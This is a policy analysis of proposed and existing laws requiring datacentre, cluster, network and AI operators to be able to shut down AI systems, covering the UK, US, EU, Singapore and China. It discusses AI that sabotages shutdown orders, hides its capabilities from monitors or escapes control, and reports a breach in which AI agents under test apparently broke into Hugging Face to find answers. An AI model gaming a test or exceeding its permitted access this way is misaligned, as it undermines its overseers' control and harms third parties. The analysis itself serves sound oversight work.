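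SB 1047 would have put a duty on operators of computing clusters as well as on AI developers. It covered clusters that could be used to train AI, had a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, and were linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second. The duty would have applied when a customer used enough computing to train a model of the kind the bill targeted, which took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. At full theoretical speed, the smallest cluster covered would need 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. The operator would have had to know who the customer was and be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

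The shutdown clause in California's SB 1047 suits a datacentre better than either 2026 proposal, because it would have isolated one customer and left the rest of the building running. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings. SB 53, the narrower AI safety law that California adopted in 2025, has no equivalent clause.

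### What they must be able to stop

Under new clause 12, a minister could direct the shutdown of a datacentre or of an AI system that it uses or deploys. The clause doesn't provide for narrower measures, such as suspending an account or slowing a model down. "Shutdown" is also undefined, so it's unclear whether an operator would have to delete queued tasks or cut a system's access to other services.

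H.R. 9917 goes into more detail. A covered company would have to be able to:

- stop inference, which means running the trained model to answer requests;
- end users' access to the model;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the technology down.

When writing the rules, the department must also consider, but need not adopt, a wider set of graduated measures. These include throttling the model or its share of computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

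The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a term that very probably comes from *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023). The paper draws on incident response in cyber-security and other industries to set out what a developer can do when a model proves dangerous after release. The options include restricting particular users, limiting how often people can call the model, removing capabilities, blocking certain uses and, at the extreme, shutting the model down. Each has a counterpart in the bill. The paper also describes the work before and after a correction, including preparation, monitoring and recovery, but the bill includes much less of this.

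O'Brien, Ee and Williams limited their proposals to models whose developer controls access, such as those customers use over the internet. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot suspend access for people who have downloaded them. The bill has the same weakness, but it does require the department to consider how companies release weights when updating the definitions.

The list of required capabilities mentions inference but not training. The phrase "shut down such technology" may be broad enough to include a training run, but SB 1047 covered training explicitly, and a drafter worried about models before their release should do the same.

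None of this helps much with operational AI, where the aim is to take control away from a system while keeping the service running. As introduced, Montana's bill addressed that directly. It would have required anyone who deployed an AI system that controlled critical infrastructure to be able to disable the system's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Deployers would also have had to consider the disruption from a shutdown, and to review and test annually a policy that included a fallback.

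The enacted version requires only a risk-management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company could include a shutdown procedure in its policy, but the Act does not require one. The Act's main provision makes shutdown powers harder to justify, because any state restriction on the private use of computing for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. An order to close a dangerous datacentre might well pass that test, but a routine duty to install equipment might be less likely to.

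PauseAI UK's draft covers operational AI most fully. It would require operators of essential activities to identify which functions must continue, be able to run them in a reduced mode without the AI, and be able to disable or isolate the AI. The group argues that an operator with no fallback has an incentive to keep a compromised system running, since switching it off would cause immediate and visible harm. This seems right, and it means that if the law required an off switch but no fallback, operators might be unwilling to use the switch.

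### What would justify an order

Under new clause 12, the Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that a relevant computer system has been compromised, that an AI system used or deployed by a datacentre caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it is reasonably likely to lead to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, a significant loss of national security capability, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Sobel told the Commons that this matched the high-impact threshold in the national risk register, the government's list of major threats, but the clause does not mention the register or give any figures.

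The clause is narrower than Sobel's account of it. In a debate on 2 June, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), Sobel said it would cover AI-driven cyber-attacks and the development of superintelligent AI in UK datacentres, and that the government could act on sufficient evidence that things "will go wrong". But the clause applies only once a compromise exists. It also defines "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. A laboratory's unreleased model is not available to either, so if one escaped during development, the minister would arguably have no power to shut down the model or the building.

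The Lords version closes most of this gap. It requires only that the AI causing the compromise be "operating from data centres", whether or not the public can use it. A minister could then close the site where an unreleased model was running, but could not order the shutdown of the model alone, because that power still covers only systems deployed on a substantial scale. This is odd, since the narrower measure might work best in that case.

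ControlAI emphasises that the amendment could be the first law to define superintelligence. The definition has little practical effect, because it appears only in a list of topics for a six-monthly report to Parliament and does not affect when a minister may act.

In the American bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an order after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

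- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the technology down;
- unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the AI of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. Like new clause 12, the bill allows an order only after something has gone wrong, although three of the four kinds of incident could happen before anyone suffers harm.

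An event counts only if it happens outside red-teaming or other structured testing. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and under the bill's definition it must take place in a controlled environment. The exclusion makes sense because testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and a company that had to report to the government each time they succeeded might test less.

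The bill's exclusion for testing could, however, cover the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test. The breach is very unlikely to have influenced the wording, because the published text has a drafting date of 13 July 2026, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI could argue that its agents were taking a structured test throughout, and that they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. The more natural reading is that the exclusion ended when the agents reached the internet, because they had then left the controlled environment. But the bill requires a controlled environment only for red-teaming, and it does not define "other structured testing".

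Even on the more natural reading, the breach may not count as a loss-of-control scenario. OpenAI wanted its models to solve the test, so they arguably pursued the intended goal by an unintended method. The definition's examples include an AI that alters safety restrictions without permission, which may be close enough, but a court could decide either way. The uncertainty affects both the duty to report incidents within 15 days and the Secretary's power to issue an order, which requires a covered incident. A drafter could solve the problem by excluding only events whose effects stay inside the test environment.

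Neither proposal requires advice from an independent technical body before an order. In the earlier calculation, 92% of alarms were false, so a minister who acted on a single alarm of that kind would probably lack "reasonable grounds" in any ordinary sense. But the clause does not require officials to know how often their alarms are wrong.

### What they must install and practise

Under new clause 12, regulations "may" give the minister last-resort powers. If the minister makes such regulations, they must impose requirements on datacentre operators, but the clause itself does not oblige anyone to install anything. A government that disliked the idea could leave the clause unused for years.

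The regulations would have to cover four subjects. They would require operators to have or install the technical infrastructure needed to comply with an order. This could mean a well-designed system for isolating individual customers or just a labelled circuit breaker, depending on how a minister wrote the regulations. Operators would also have to provide secure communication channels for the minister's use. Without them, a night-shift engineer might have no reliable way to check that an order to close a datacentre came from the government, and a convincing telephone call could shut down the site.

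The regulations would also require regular emergency exercises to make sure that staff can receive a direction safely and carry it out. The clause does not specify how often the exercises must take place, or whether staff must stop something or may just talk through the procedure. The fourth subject is what an operator must do before it restarts.

Another provision would have the minister publish guidance on how planning, licensing and other public authorities can use their existing powers to support compliance. For example, a council might make shutdown equipment a condition of permission for a new datacentre, since installing it during construction would be cheaper than adding it later. Authorities would have to consider the guidance but could depart from it.

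The American bill requires companies to "maintain a technical capability" but does not require exercises. After a company confirmed that it had carried out an order, the government would verify compliance through audits, inspections or telemetry (data that the systems report automatically). The capability could therefore go without a full test until a real emergency. The cyber-security agency would have to publish shutdown standards within 180 days, and these might recommend exercises, but they would be voluntary.

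PauseAI UK's draft is stricter on this point, requiring operators to periodically test both the means of disabling the AI and the fallback, and to report the results to their regulator. The regulator would then have some evidence of which operators could comply with an order before it needed to give one. The group also suggested a milder alternative, in which the government would publish guidance within 12 months and make regulations if the guidance proved insufficient.

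### Penalties, appeals and restarting

Under new clause 12, an operator would commit an offence if it failed to meet the requirements on equipment, channels, exercises or restarting. The clause specifies no penalty, but the Lords version adds one of up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. Neither version makes it an offence to disobey the shutdown direction itself, so a drafter would need to add that offence or rely on enforcement powers elsewhere in the Bill.

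The clause's enforcement powers, by contrast, are drafted too broadly. Regulations may allow the minister to close premises and turn off systems if the minister reasonably believes that someone is committing the offence, has committed it or may be about to. Read literally, this could let a minister close a datacentre for skipping an exercise, even when there is no emergency. Sobel presented the powers as reserved for catastrophic risks, so this was probably unintended, and a few extra words would rule it out.

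Sobel also told MPs that any operator served with a direction would have an immediate right to apply to the High Court for relief, but under the clause that right arises only when the minister uses the enforcement powers. An operator that simply obeys a direction could still seek judicial review, the general procedure for challenging government decisions, but would not clearly benefit from the clause's wider remedies. These allow the court to confirm, vary or cancel the requirements, add new ones and order compensation.

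The Lords version accidentally introduces a further problem. Its new penalty provision moved the later subsections down by one, but several cross-references kept their old numbers. As printed, the duty to tell operators about the High Court refers to the subsection on prison terms instead of the one on closing premises. The parliamentary drafters would surely correct this before the clause became law.

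H.R. 9917 would impose civil penalties of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency-order provisions. Companies that correct a minor violation or technical defect within 30 days of discovering it would escape a penalty. Even the $2 million maximum exceeds the daily revenue of a company that only just meets the threshold of $500 million a year, which is about $1.4 million a day. But the penalties may be too small to deter the largest developers. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model takes in over $20 million a day, so the maximum fine would cost it less than stopping the model completely. The Secretary could also refer a case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for other relief, and this is probably the more serious threat to the largest companies.

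A company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to comply in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from the order's issue to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review it. This route is clearer than the British one, but the bill does not provide for compensation, so a company that lost revenue through a mistaken order might win its case and recover nothing under the bill.

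Compensation affects both how well the duty works and whether it is fair. An operator that expects to bear the full cost of a false stop has a reason to argue with the official on the telephone, and arguing would waste time in a real emergency. The innocent customers of a closed datacentre also lose money, and neither proposal expressly gives them a claim.

New clause 12 requires an incident report and measures to prevent a recurrence before a datacentre may resume operations, but it sets no deadline and does not specify who approves the restart. After a mistaken order there may be no incident to report and nothing to fix, so the regulations would need a quick way to restore service in that case. The American bill sets no conditions for restarting, but it requires the company to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, which would help investigators and make a restart possible.

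### New clause 12 in Parliament

MPs debated new clause 12 on 16 June 2026. According to Hansard, Sobel called the compliance costs "minimal" and argued that a single major AI-driven incident could cost far more. Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, supported the clause and drew a comparison with social media, which she said had needed attention a decade before the government began struggling to impose an age limit. Labour's Luke Myer also called for last-resort powers over datacentres.

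Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, declined to adopt the clause, mainly because the Bill already allows the Secretary of State to direct regulated companies when an actual or threatened compromise of their systems puts national security at risk. Such a direction could require a company "to cease using and isolate an AI model". Narayan described these powers as a proportionate backstop, encouraged the clause's supporters to work with the government on other ways to reduce the risks, and agreed to meet Sobel and Ward.

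This answers the claim that ministers lack authority, at least in national security cases involving regulated companies. It doesn't address whether the company could obey. PauseAI UK had raised that objection five months earlier, comparing the Bill to permission to press a button that might not exist. Narayan's example also concerns a company that uses a model, whereas Sobel wanted to be able to stop the datacentre that runs it.

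Sobel did not press the clause to a vote. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three votes that day, all on other amendments, and records that the Bill then passed its third reading without a division. MPs have therefore never formally rejected the clause. The amendments grouped for the debate included one close to PauseAI UK's ideas on reporting AI incidents, but not the shutdown duty that PauseAI UK proposed.

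The Bill reached the Lords on 17 June and had its second reading there on 14 July, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Grand Committee began detailed scrutiny on 1 September. That committee does not hold votes, so an amendment can succeed there only if nobody objects. Besides the last-resort clause, Clement-Jones proposed letting the AI Security Institute set standards for certain advanced systems and require companies to suspend those that failed to meet them. Kidron proposed that certain AI services should need the institute's approval before release in the UK. Their providers would first have to show that the services could not evade human oversight or shutdown. No current test can prove this for a capable model, so a strict reading of the requirement might keep many products off the market.

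The government tabled its own AI clause on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber-security incidents occur and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. A developer, even one based abroad, could fall under the Bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or a datacentre used its model.

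On these accounts, the government's clause covers inspection and testing rather than shutdown. It could still help a shutdown duty work, because it would apply to the foreign developers who hold the logins for narrow stops, and inspectors could ask whether those stops work. Smith objects that the UK depends on American and Chinese models and that regulation may delay access to them. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. These delays matter, but the figures don't show how much a shutdown duty would add to them.

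By late October the Bill was not yet law. Smith expected the main scrutiny of the government's clause on Monday 26 October, at the last stage for substantial amendments. The Bill would then still need a third reading in the Lords, agreement between the two Houses and royal assent. A company preparing to comply should check whether the final Act includes the government's clause, and then check any regulations made under it. The American bill has less time left, because it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, its sponsors could introduce it again.

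### The gap for telecommunications

The table compares the five approaches, with the Lords changes to new clause 12 in brackets and PauseAI UK's draft in the last column.

| | UK new clause 12 | US H.R. 9917 | California SB 1047, cluster clause | Montana bill as introduced | UK draft for essential services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who complies | Operators of datacentres used for AI (and large AI providers) | Large sellers of access to the costliest models | Operators of very large computing clusters | Deployers of AI that controls critical infrastructure | Operators of essential activities |
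| What they must be able to stop | A datacentre or an AI system | A model, a user's access, an account or a pattern of use | One customer's training and models | The AI's control of the infrastructure | Autonomous or adaptive AI in their systems |
| What justifies an order | A compromise linked to AI that poses a catastrophic risk | A covered incident outside structured testing | No order needed | No order needed | A security or safety reason |
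| Who gives it | Secretary of State | Secretary of Homeland Security | No official named | No official named | The operator's regulator |
| Speed | Not stated | As soon as practicable | Promptly | Within a reasonable time | Not stated |
| Exercises or tests | Regular exercises | None required | None required | Yearly test | Periodic tests, with results reported |
| Fallback operation | Not required | For the department to consider | Not required | Required | Required |
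| Maximum penalty | Not stated (two years in prison) | $2 million a day, or $20 million over an emergency order | $50,000 at first, then $100,000, up to $10 million in all | Not stated | Not stated |
| Appeal | High Court, against enforcement action | Petition within 48 hours, then a federal appeals court | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Compensation | At the court's discretion | None | None | None | None |
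| Before restarting | Incident report and preventive measures | No conditions | No conditions | No conditions | No conditions |

None of these texts sets a time limit in minutes or hours, so an operator that needed two days to stop a model could claim to comply with any of them. They also don't require that people be able to complete the stop without help from the AI or from systems it controls. Montana's original bill came closest, with its provision for a return to human control.

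Telecommunications operators fall almost entirely outside the two main proposals. New clause 12 affects them only through datacentres they own, and a site that serves only its owner has to reach ten megawatts to count. Masts, exchanges and most equipment rooms in a mobile network would not qualify. H.R. 9917 does not cover the AI that an operator uses to run its own network.

New clause 12 could make a network less safe. It allows a minister to shut down AI that someone has made available to essential services. Suppose a mobile operator's traffic-routing AI runs in a commercial datacentre, and the network counts as an essential service under the clause. The minister could order the datacentre to stop the AI, and the datacentre would have practised doing so. But the clause would not have required the mobile operator to check that calls still connect without it. The American bill mentions moving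 dependent operations to a backup, but any duty would fall on the company that sells the model, which cannot build a backup for another company's network.

PauseAI UK's draft is the best starting point for filling this gap because it puts the duty on whoever runs the service and treats the fallback as part of the shutdown. Whether it would bind a mobile operator depends on which activities the Bill and its regulations count as essential. A drafter would need to name network operators expressly, set a time limit for withdrawing the AI, and require that staff can withdraw it without using anything it controls.

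## Existing powers that could impose it

Governments could impose parts of a shutdown duty without passing new clause 12, H.R. 9917 or similar legislation. Ministers and regulators already hold powers over telecommunications networks, and several countries are extending similar powers to datacentres. Most of these powers let them order a shutdown, but fewer let them require a company to prepare for one, and fewer still let them require it to test its preparations. No government appears to have used any of these powers to require companies to maintain a means of switching off AI.

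### Datacentres under the UK Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give ministers considerable power even without new clause 12. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to return to the Bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Once the Bill becomes law, ministers will still need to make secondary legislation before the datacentre rules take effect.

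Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise datacentres above the Bill's megawatt thresholds. The law firm Gowling WLG says the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would designate the operators and issue a code of practice, while Ofcom would monitor and enforce compliance. Operators would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to their systems and keep their services running. The UK government says Ofcom could enter premises, interview staff, order interim security measures and impose fines.

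Clause 29(1) contains the most important power for a shutdown duty. According to UK Parliament, it allows ministers to make regulations to reduce the risk of "security or operational compromises" to relevant systems and limit the harm from such compromises. New clause 12 uses the same power for its last-resort powers. A minister could probably use it as it stands to require that staff be able to disconnect an AI controller from a datacentre's cooling plant within ten minutes. A controller that lets the servers overheat compromises the operator's own systems, so the requirement fits the purpose of the clause.

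The Bill fits hosted AI less well, because a tenant's model may attack computers elsewhere without disrupting the datacentre's power, cooling or security. Gowling WLG reads the Bill's requirements as focused on the operator's own networks and systems, which would exclude most of what a colocation company's tenants run. Regulations could more easily reach models run by a cloud company's customers, because the company owns the servers.

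The Bill as MPs debated it did not expressly require regular testing. The Liberal Democrats proposed a new clause 11 that would have required periodic tests and given regulators the results on request, according to Westminster Brief. Without such a clause, the code of practice could still recommend shutdown exercises, and Ofcom could ask for evidence of them. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) state that a regulator's information notice can require a company to generate information it would not otherwise have, and that the notice can go to someone outside the UK. Ofcom could therefore ask a foreign cloud company how long its staff take to suspend an account. The company might object that a request for information cannot oblige it to run an exercise, and the notes do not settle whether it can.

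The maximum fine for the more serious breaches would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Operators would also have to report incidents that significantly affect their service, with a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. A shutdown triggered in error that took a large site offline would very probably have to be reported, so Ofcom would gradually collect evidence of how often shutdowns go wrong.

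The Lords' National Resilience Committee found that the Bill falls short of introducing the security standards the country needs, according to *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). An amendment tabled by Lord Clement-Jones could further weaken the regime as a means of requiring a shutdown capability. Under it, companies that meet recognised standards, such as ISO 27001 for information security, would be presumed to comply with the matching duties. ISO 27001 isn't about stopping AI, so a drafter who wants a shutdown capability should make it a separate requirement that a general security certificate cannot satisfy.

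### Ministerial directions under the UK Bill

Clause 43 of the Bill contains the national-security power that Kanishka Narayan cited to MPs. It covers actual or threatened compromises of a regulated company's systems. To issue a direction, the minister must consider it necessary and proportionate, and must give the company a set time to comply.

The UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities* describes the power as a response to "imminent or live threats", so it is poorly suited to imposing a permanent duty on every operator. A minister could more plausibly use it to make operators prepare for a particular threat. For example, if intelligence agencies learned that attackers were trying to take over the AI controllers in three datacentres, the minister could probably order the operators of those sites to set up and rehearse a way of disconnecting those controllers.

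The minister could then have the regulator check the company's progress, inspect its premises and examine its plan for complying. The maximum penalty for disobeying a direction would be £17 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher, with up to £100,000 a day for a continuing breach. The minister would normally have to consult the company first, but could skip this on national security grounds. A company that thought a direction was mistaken could seek judicial review. Clement-Jones proposed a fuller appeal against enforcement decisions and penalties, in which a tribunal would decide whether the decision was right as well as lawful.

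In August 2026 the government tabled a second kind of direction, aimed at risky suppliers, in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026). These vendor-related directions could restrict the use of a supplier's goods or services, or require "removing, disabling or modifying" goods. The minister would need only to consider that a national-security risk "could arise" from their use. They are better suited to preparation than clause 43 because nobody has to show that an attack is under way or threatened.

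Suppose that many datacentres bought an AI cooling controller from a company with links to a hostile state. The minister could direct them to remove it, or to keep it only if staff could disable it and run the plant by fixed rules. But each direction has to name the supplier and the product, so the minister could not use one to cover operational AI in general. A direction also could not cover AI that an operator had built for itself, because the risk must come from something another person provides.

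Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, notes that the proposed power to block suppliers closely follows the one ministers used to remove the Chinese company Huawei from 5G networks. It has fewer safeguards for the supplier, and ministers could forbid the recipient to discuss the order. Secrecy would make a shutdown harder to test, since an exercise involves contractors, night-shift staff and often the customers whose systems might stop.

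The same amendments would let ministers give both kinds of direction to companies outside the Bill's normal scope if they carry on essential activities or provide essential goods or services. Both Houses would have to approve regulations specifying those companies. In an urgent case the regulations could take effect at once but would lapse after 28 days without approval. The UK government's *Power to direct regulators* describes a separate power that would let a minister direct the regulators themselves when national security is at risk. That could be the quicker way to reach a whole sector, because one instruction to Ofcom could replace dozens to companies.

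### UK telecommunications networks

Public telecommunications networks already have their own security law, the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, which amended the Communications Act 2003. It obliges providers to identify and reduce the risk of "security compromises" and to prepare for them. The definition includes anything that compromises the availability, performance or functionality of a network. It would cover an AI controller turning down the power of several hundred masts, whether the cause was an attacker or a bad measurement.

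The Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 require providers to keep copies of the information needed to restore the network, have procedures for dealing with a compromise, and carry out tests at appropriate intervals, including simulated attacks. Ofcom can also serve an assessment notice that requires a provider to run specified tests. A provider that breaches its security duties can be fined up to 10% of turnover.

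One of these regulations comes very close to a duty of fallback operation. It requires network providers to take appropriate and proportionate measures so that, if necessary, they can run the network without relying on people, equipment or stored data outside the UK. Ministers could add a similar requirement that providers be able to run the network without operational AI. Providers already know how to comply with this kind of rule by listing what they depend on, building a substitute and showing Ofcom that it works.

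Changing the regulations would also be fairly quick. The government began consulting on the first set in March 2022, and they took effect that October. Compliance took longer because the accompanying code of practice gave the largest operators until March 2024 to complete even the first group of measures.

In October 2022 the government used the Act's other main power, the designated vendor direction, to issue directions on Huawei to 35 operators. These set a deadline of the end of 2027 for removing Huawei equipment from 5G networks. The power can therefore force operators to take equipment out of service, but in this case they had years to buy replacements. The case provides little evidence about whether operators could disable a supplier's software within hours.

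Section 132 of the Communications Act is much blunter. If the Secretary of State reasonably believes it necessary to protect the public or national security, they can require Ofcom to suspend or restrict a provider's right to operate a network or service. The provider can make representations afterwards, and Ofcom can make it compensate its customers. The power to restrict might cover a ban on using a particular AI controller, but the section doesn't require anyone to prepare for such an order or practise carrying it out. Ministers do not appear to have used the section against a major network.

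Similarly, mobile operators' radio licences let Ofcom require them to close down their transmitters temporarily if the authorities declare a national or local state of emergency. Both powers act on the network itself, which people usually need most when its AI goes wrong.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the fallback for situations that no other law covers. Part 1 requires telephone network operators to cooperate and share information with the emergency services for emergency planning. Part 2 lets ministers make temporary regulations when an emergency has happened or is about to happen and existing law might be too slow or too weak. Ministers could use these regulations to order almost any datacentre or network to stop an AI system. The regulations expire after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days at most, so they are unsuitable for imposing a duty to install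 equipment and train staff. Ministers chose not to use Part 2 even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit stop requirement of any law in force. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The provider must test the system before selling it. The company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must suspend its use if it presents a serious enough risk.

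Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include AI that serves as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure. This infrastructure includes datacentres, cloud services and public telecommunications networks, but it is doubtful that the rule covers most of their operational AI. The Act defines a safety component partly as one whose failure endangers people or property, which arguably includes a controller that could cut off emergency calls if it failed. But the Act's recitals, which courts use to interpret it, describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, such as the fire-alarm controls of a cloud computing centre. On that reading, an AI that routes traffic falls outside the rule because the network needs it to function.

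Amendments adopted in 2026 also gave operators more time, moving the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system on the market by then will be exempt from most of the requirements unless its design changes significantly. Even when Article 14 applies, a stop button on the AI does not guarantee that the network works without it. The article's phrase "a safe state" describes the halted AI system, so a network operator would still need its own fallback.

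For hosted AI, the Act relies on the companies that develop the models. The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can impose fines if the provider refuses. This procedure suits a model that has proved dangerous over weeks or months. It places no duty on the datacentre where the model runs, and it would be too slow for an official investigating an attack in progress.

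NIS2, the EU's 2022 cyber-security directive, imposes duties directly on datacentre, cloud and telecommunications companies through each country's legislation. They must manage risks of every kind, including system failures, and plan for business continuity and crises. National authorities can inspect them and issue binding instructions.

A Commission regulation from 2024 adds detail for datacentre and cloud companies, but not for telecommunications networks. Their incident response procedures must include containment, which means stopping the effects of an incident from spreading. They must test these procedures, and their continuity and recovery plans, at planned intervals. An inspector could reasonably ask a cloud company how it would contain an AI agent that had taken over administrator accounts, and when it last practised doing so. However, the regulation doesn't mention AI shutdown,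 so the company could reasonably choose to practise for a different kind of incident.

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for disasters, sabotage and other disruptions, but it exempts digital infrastructure from its main resilience duties because NIS2 already covers that sector. Member states may adopt stricter national rules, so a country could still add a shutdown duty.

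### The United States

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president power to close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. The president can close wired communications only if there is a war or the threat of one. A president might argue that a datacentre's network connections are facilities for wire communication, but a court could easily disagree, because a computer training a model is not communicating.

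The power has supported a standing, rehearsed shutdown plan before. In December 1951 President Truman used it to authorise controls on broadcasting that became part of CONELRAD, a plan to stop Soviet bombers from navigating by American radio signals. During an alert, most stations had to go off the air, and the rest moved to one of two shared frequencies to broadcast instructions to the public. Stations practised this in drills until a new system replaced CONELRAD in 1963. The plan combined an order, a standing capability, tests and a reduced service for the public, which is more than most of the 2026 proposals would require. However, it covered broadcasters that already held federal licences, and no comparable federal licence exists for datacentres.

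Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303) covers shutdowns of mobile networks in the United States. American officials adopted it in 2006, after the 2005 London bombings raised the fear that terrorists would use phones to detonate bombs. State homeland-security advisers or federal officials can ask for a shutdown in a particular area. A federal coordination centre checks that the request is genuine, asks questions to establish whether the shutdown is necessary, and then contacts the mobile operators. It also coordinates restoring service.

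That call-back step lets a night-shift engineer check that an order is real, and a shutdown duty for AI could copy it. SOP 303 is a poor model in many other ways, because it is voluntary, has no statute behind it, and is mostly secret. In 2015 a federal appeals court accepted the government's grounds for withholding the text from a privacy group. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether anyone tests the procedure, and no use of it has been publicly confirmed. The best-known American shutdown bypassed it. In August 2011 the San Francisco Bay Area's transit agency used equipment it controlled to switch off mobile service in several of its stations and disrupt a protest.

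Texas has gone furthest in requiring hardware. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, applies to new electricity customers with a demand of 75 megawatts or more, which includes many AI datacentres. If they connect after 31 December 2025, they and their utility must first install the equipment needed to cut their load when the grid operator orders emergency power cuts. Because installation is a condition of connection, companies have a strong incentive to comply.

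However, cutting off a datacentre's grid supply does not necessarily stop the AI inside. The site has batteries and generators, and the Texas law lets the grid operator call on large customers to use their backup generation in an emergency. An AI shutdown would have to disable these backup supplies as well. The Texas switch also serves the grid, whose operators have their own reasons to worry about large loads disconnecting suddenly, and the law does not itself require regular drills. Still, the law shows that a legislature can make installing disconnection equipment a condition of building a datacentre.

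### Singapore and China

Singapore passed a law on 7 October 2026 that gives its regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, unusually flexible powers over large datacentres. The Authority will license datacentres that need at least ten megawatts for their computing equipment, and cloud companies that earn an average of more than S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. About two-thirds of the country's 70 datacentres cross the thresholds, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026).

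Licensees will need business continuity and disaster recovery plans. The government intends the law to cover technical failures and power or cooling problems as well as cyber-attacks, according to *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* from MDDI, the country's digital ministry. A failure of AI-run cooling would therefore fall within the law's purpose. Officials are still working on the detailed requirements, which will appear in subsidiary legislation and codes of practice.

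The Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) lets the regulator attach any conditions it chooses to a licence and change them later, after giving the company at least 28 days to comment. The law does not mention AI shutdown, but the regulator could use a licence condition to require a cloud company to be able to suspend any customer's model within 15 minutes. The condition could apply to one company, one class of companies or all of them. The regulator can order audits of compliance with the law and its codes, so a shutdown requirement would be easier to check if it were also in a code.

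The law's emergency power is less suitable. A minister can order any person to take measures against a serious and imminent threat to the country, but only if that threat arises from a danger to the continuous provision of a licensed service. The power exists to keep datacentres running. It might justify disconnecting an AI that was about to disable a cloud service, but it would be hard to use against a model that attacked hospitals from a datacentre that was working normally.

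People who obey an order in good faith are free from civil and criminal liability, which gives an operator one less reason to dispute it. But customers who lose money because of a mistaken order could not recover it from the operator.

In China, the Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical information infrastructure to draw up emergency plans and hold regular drills. It also allows the authorities, with State Council approval, to temporarily restrict network communications in a particular region for reasons of security and public order. The authorities imposed a restriction of this kind before the law existed, cutting off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months from July 2009.

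China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, come closer to a graded stop. Providers that find illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. If they find a user engaged in illegal activity, they must take measures such as warning the user, limiting functions, or suspending or ending the service. These duties concern the use of a working system and don't require a tested way to shut down a model that has escaped its operator's control.

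### Licences, contracts and the White House accord

Telecommunications regulators elsewhere can often do what Singapore's can, because operators need a licence or must follow general conditions. In the UK, an Ofcom condition requires providers to keep phone and internet services available as far as possible during a disaster and to maintain access to the emergency services. Ofcom could extend that condition to require evidence that emergency calls still work after staff withdraw the AI, though it would have to consult first.

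Governments are also large customers. A health service that rents cloud computing could require the supplier to be able to stop one AI system without interrupting access to patient records, and to demonstrate this every year. A contract can require shutdown within a set number of minutes, which none of the bills does, and can take effect at the next renewal. But it binds only companies that want the business, and usually covers only the systems that the customer uses.

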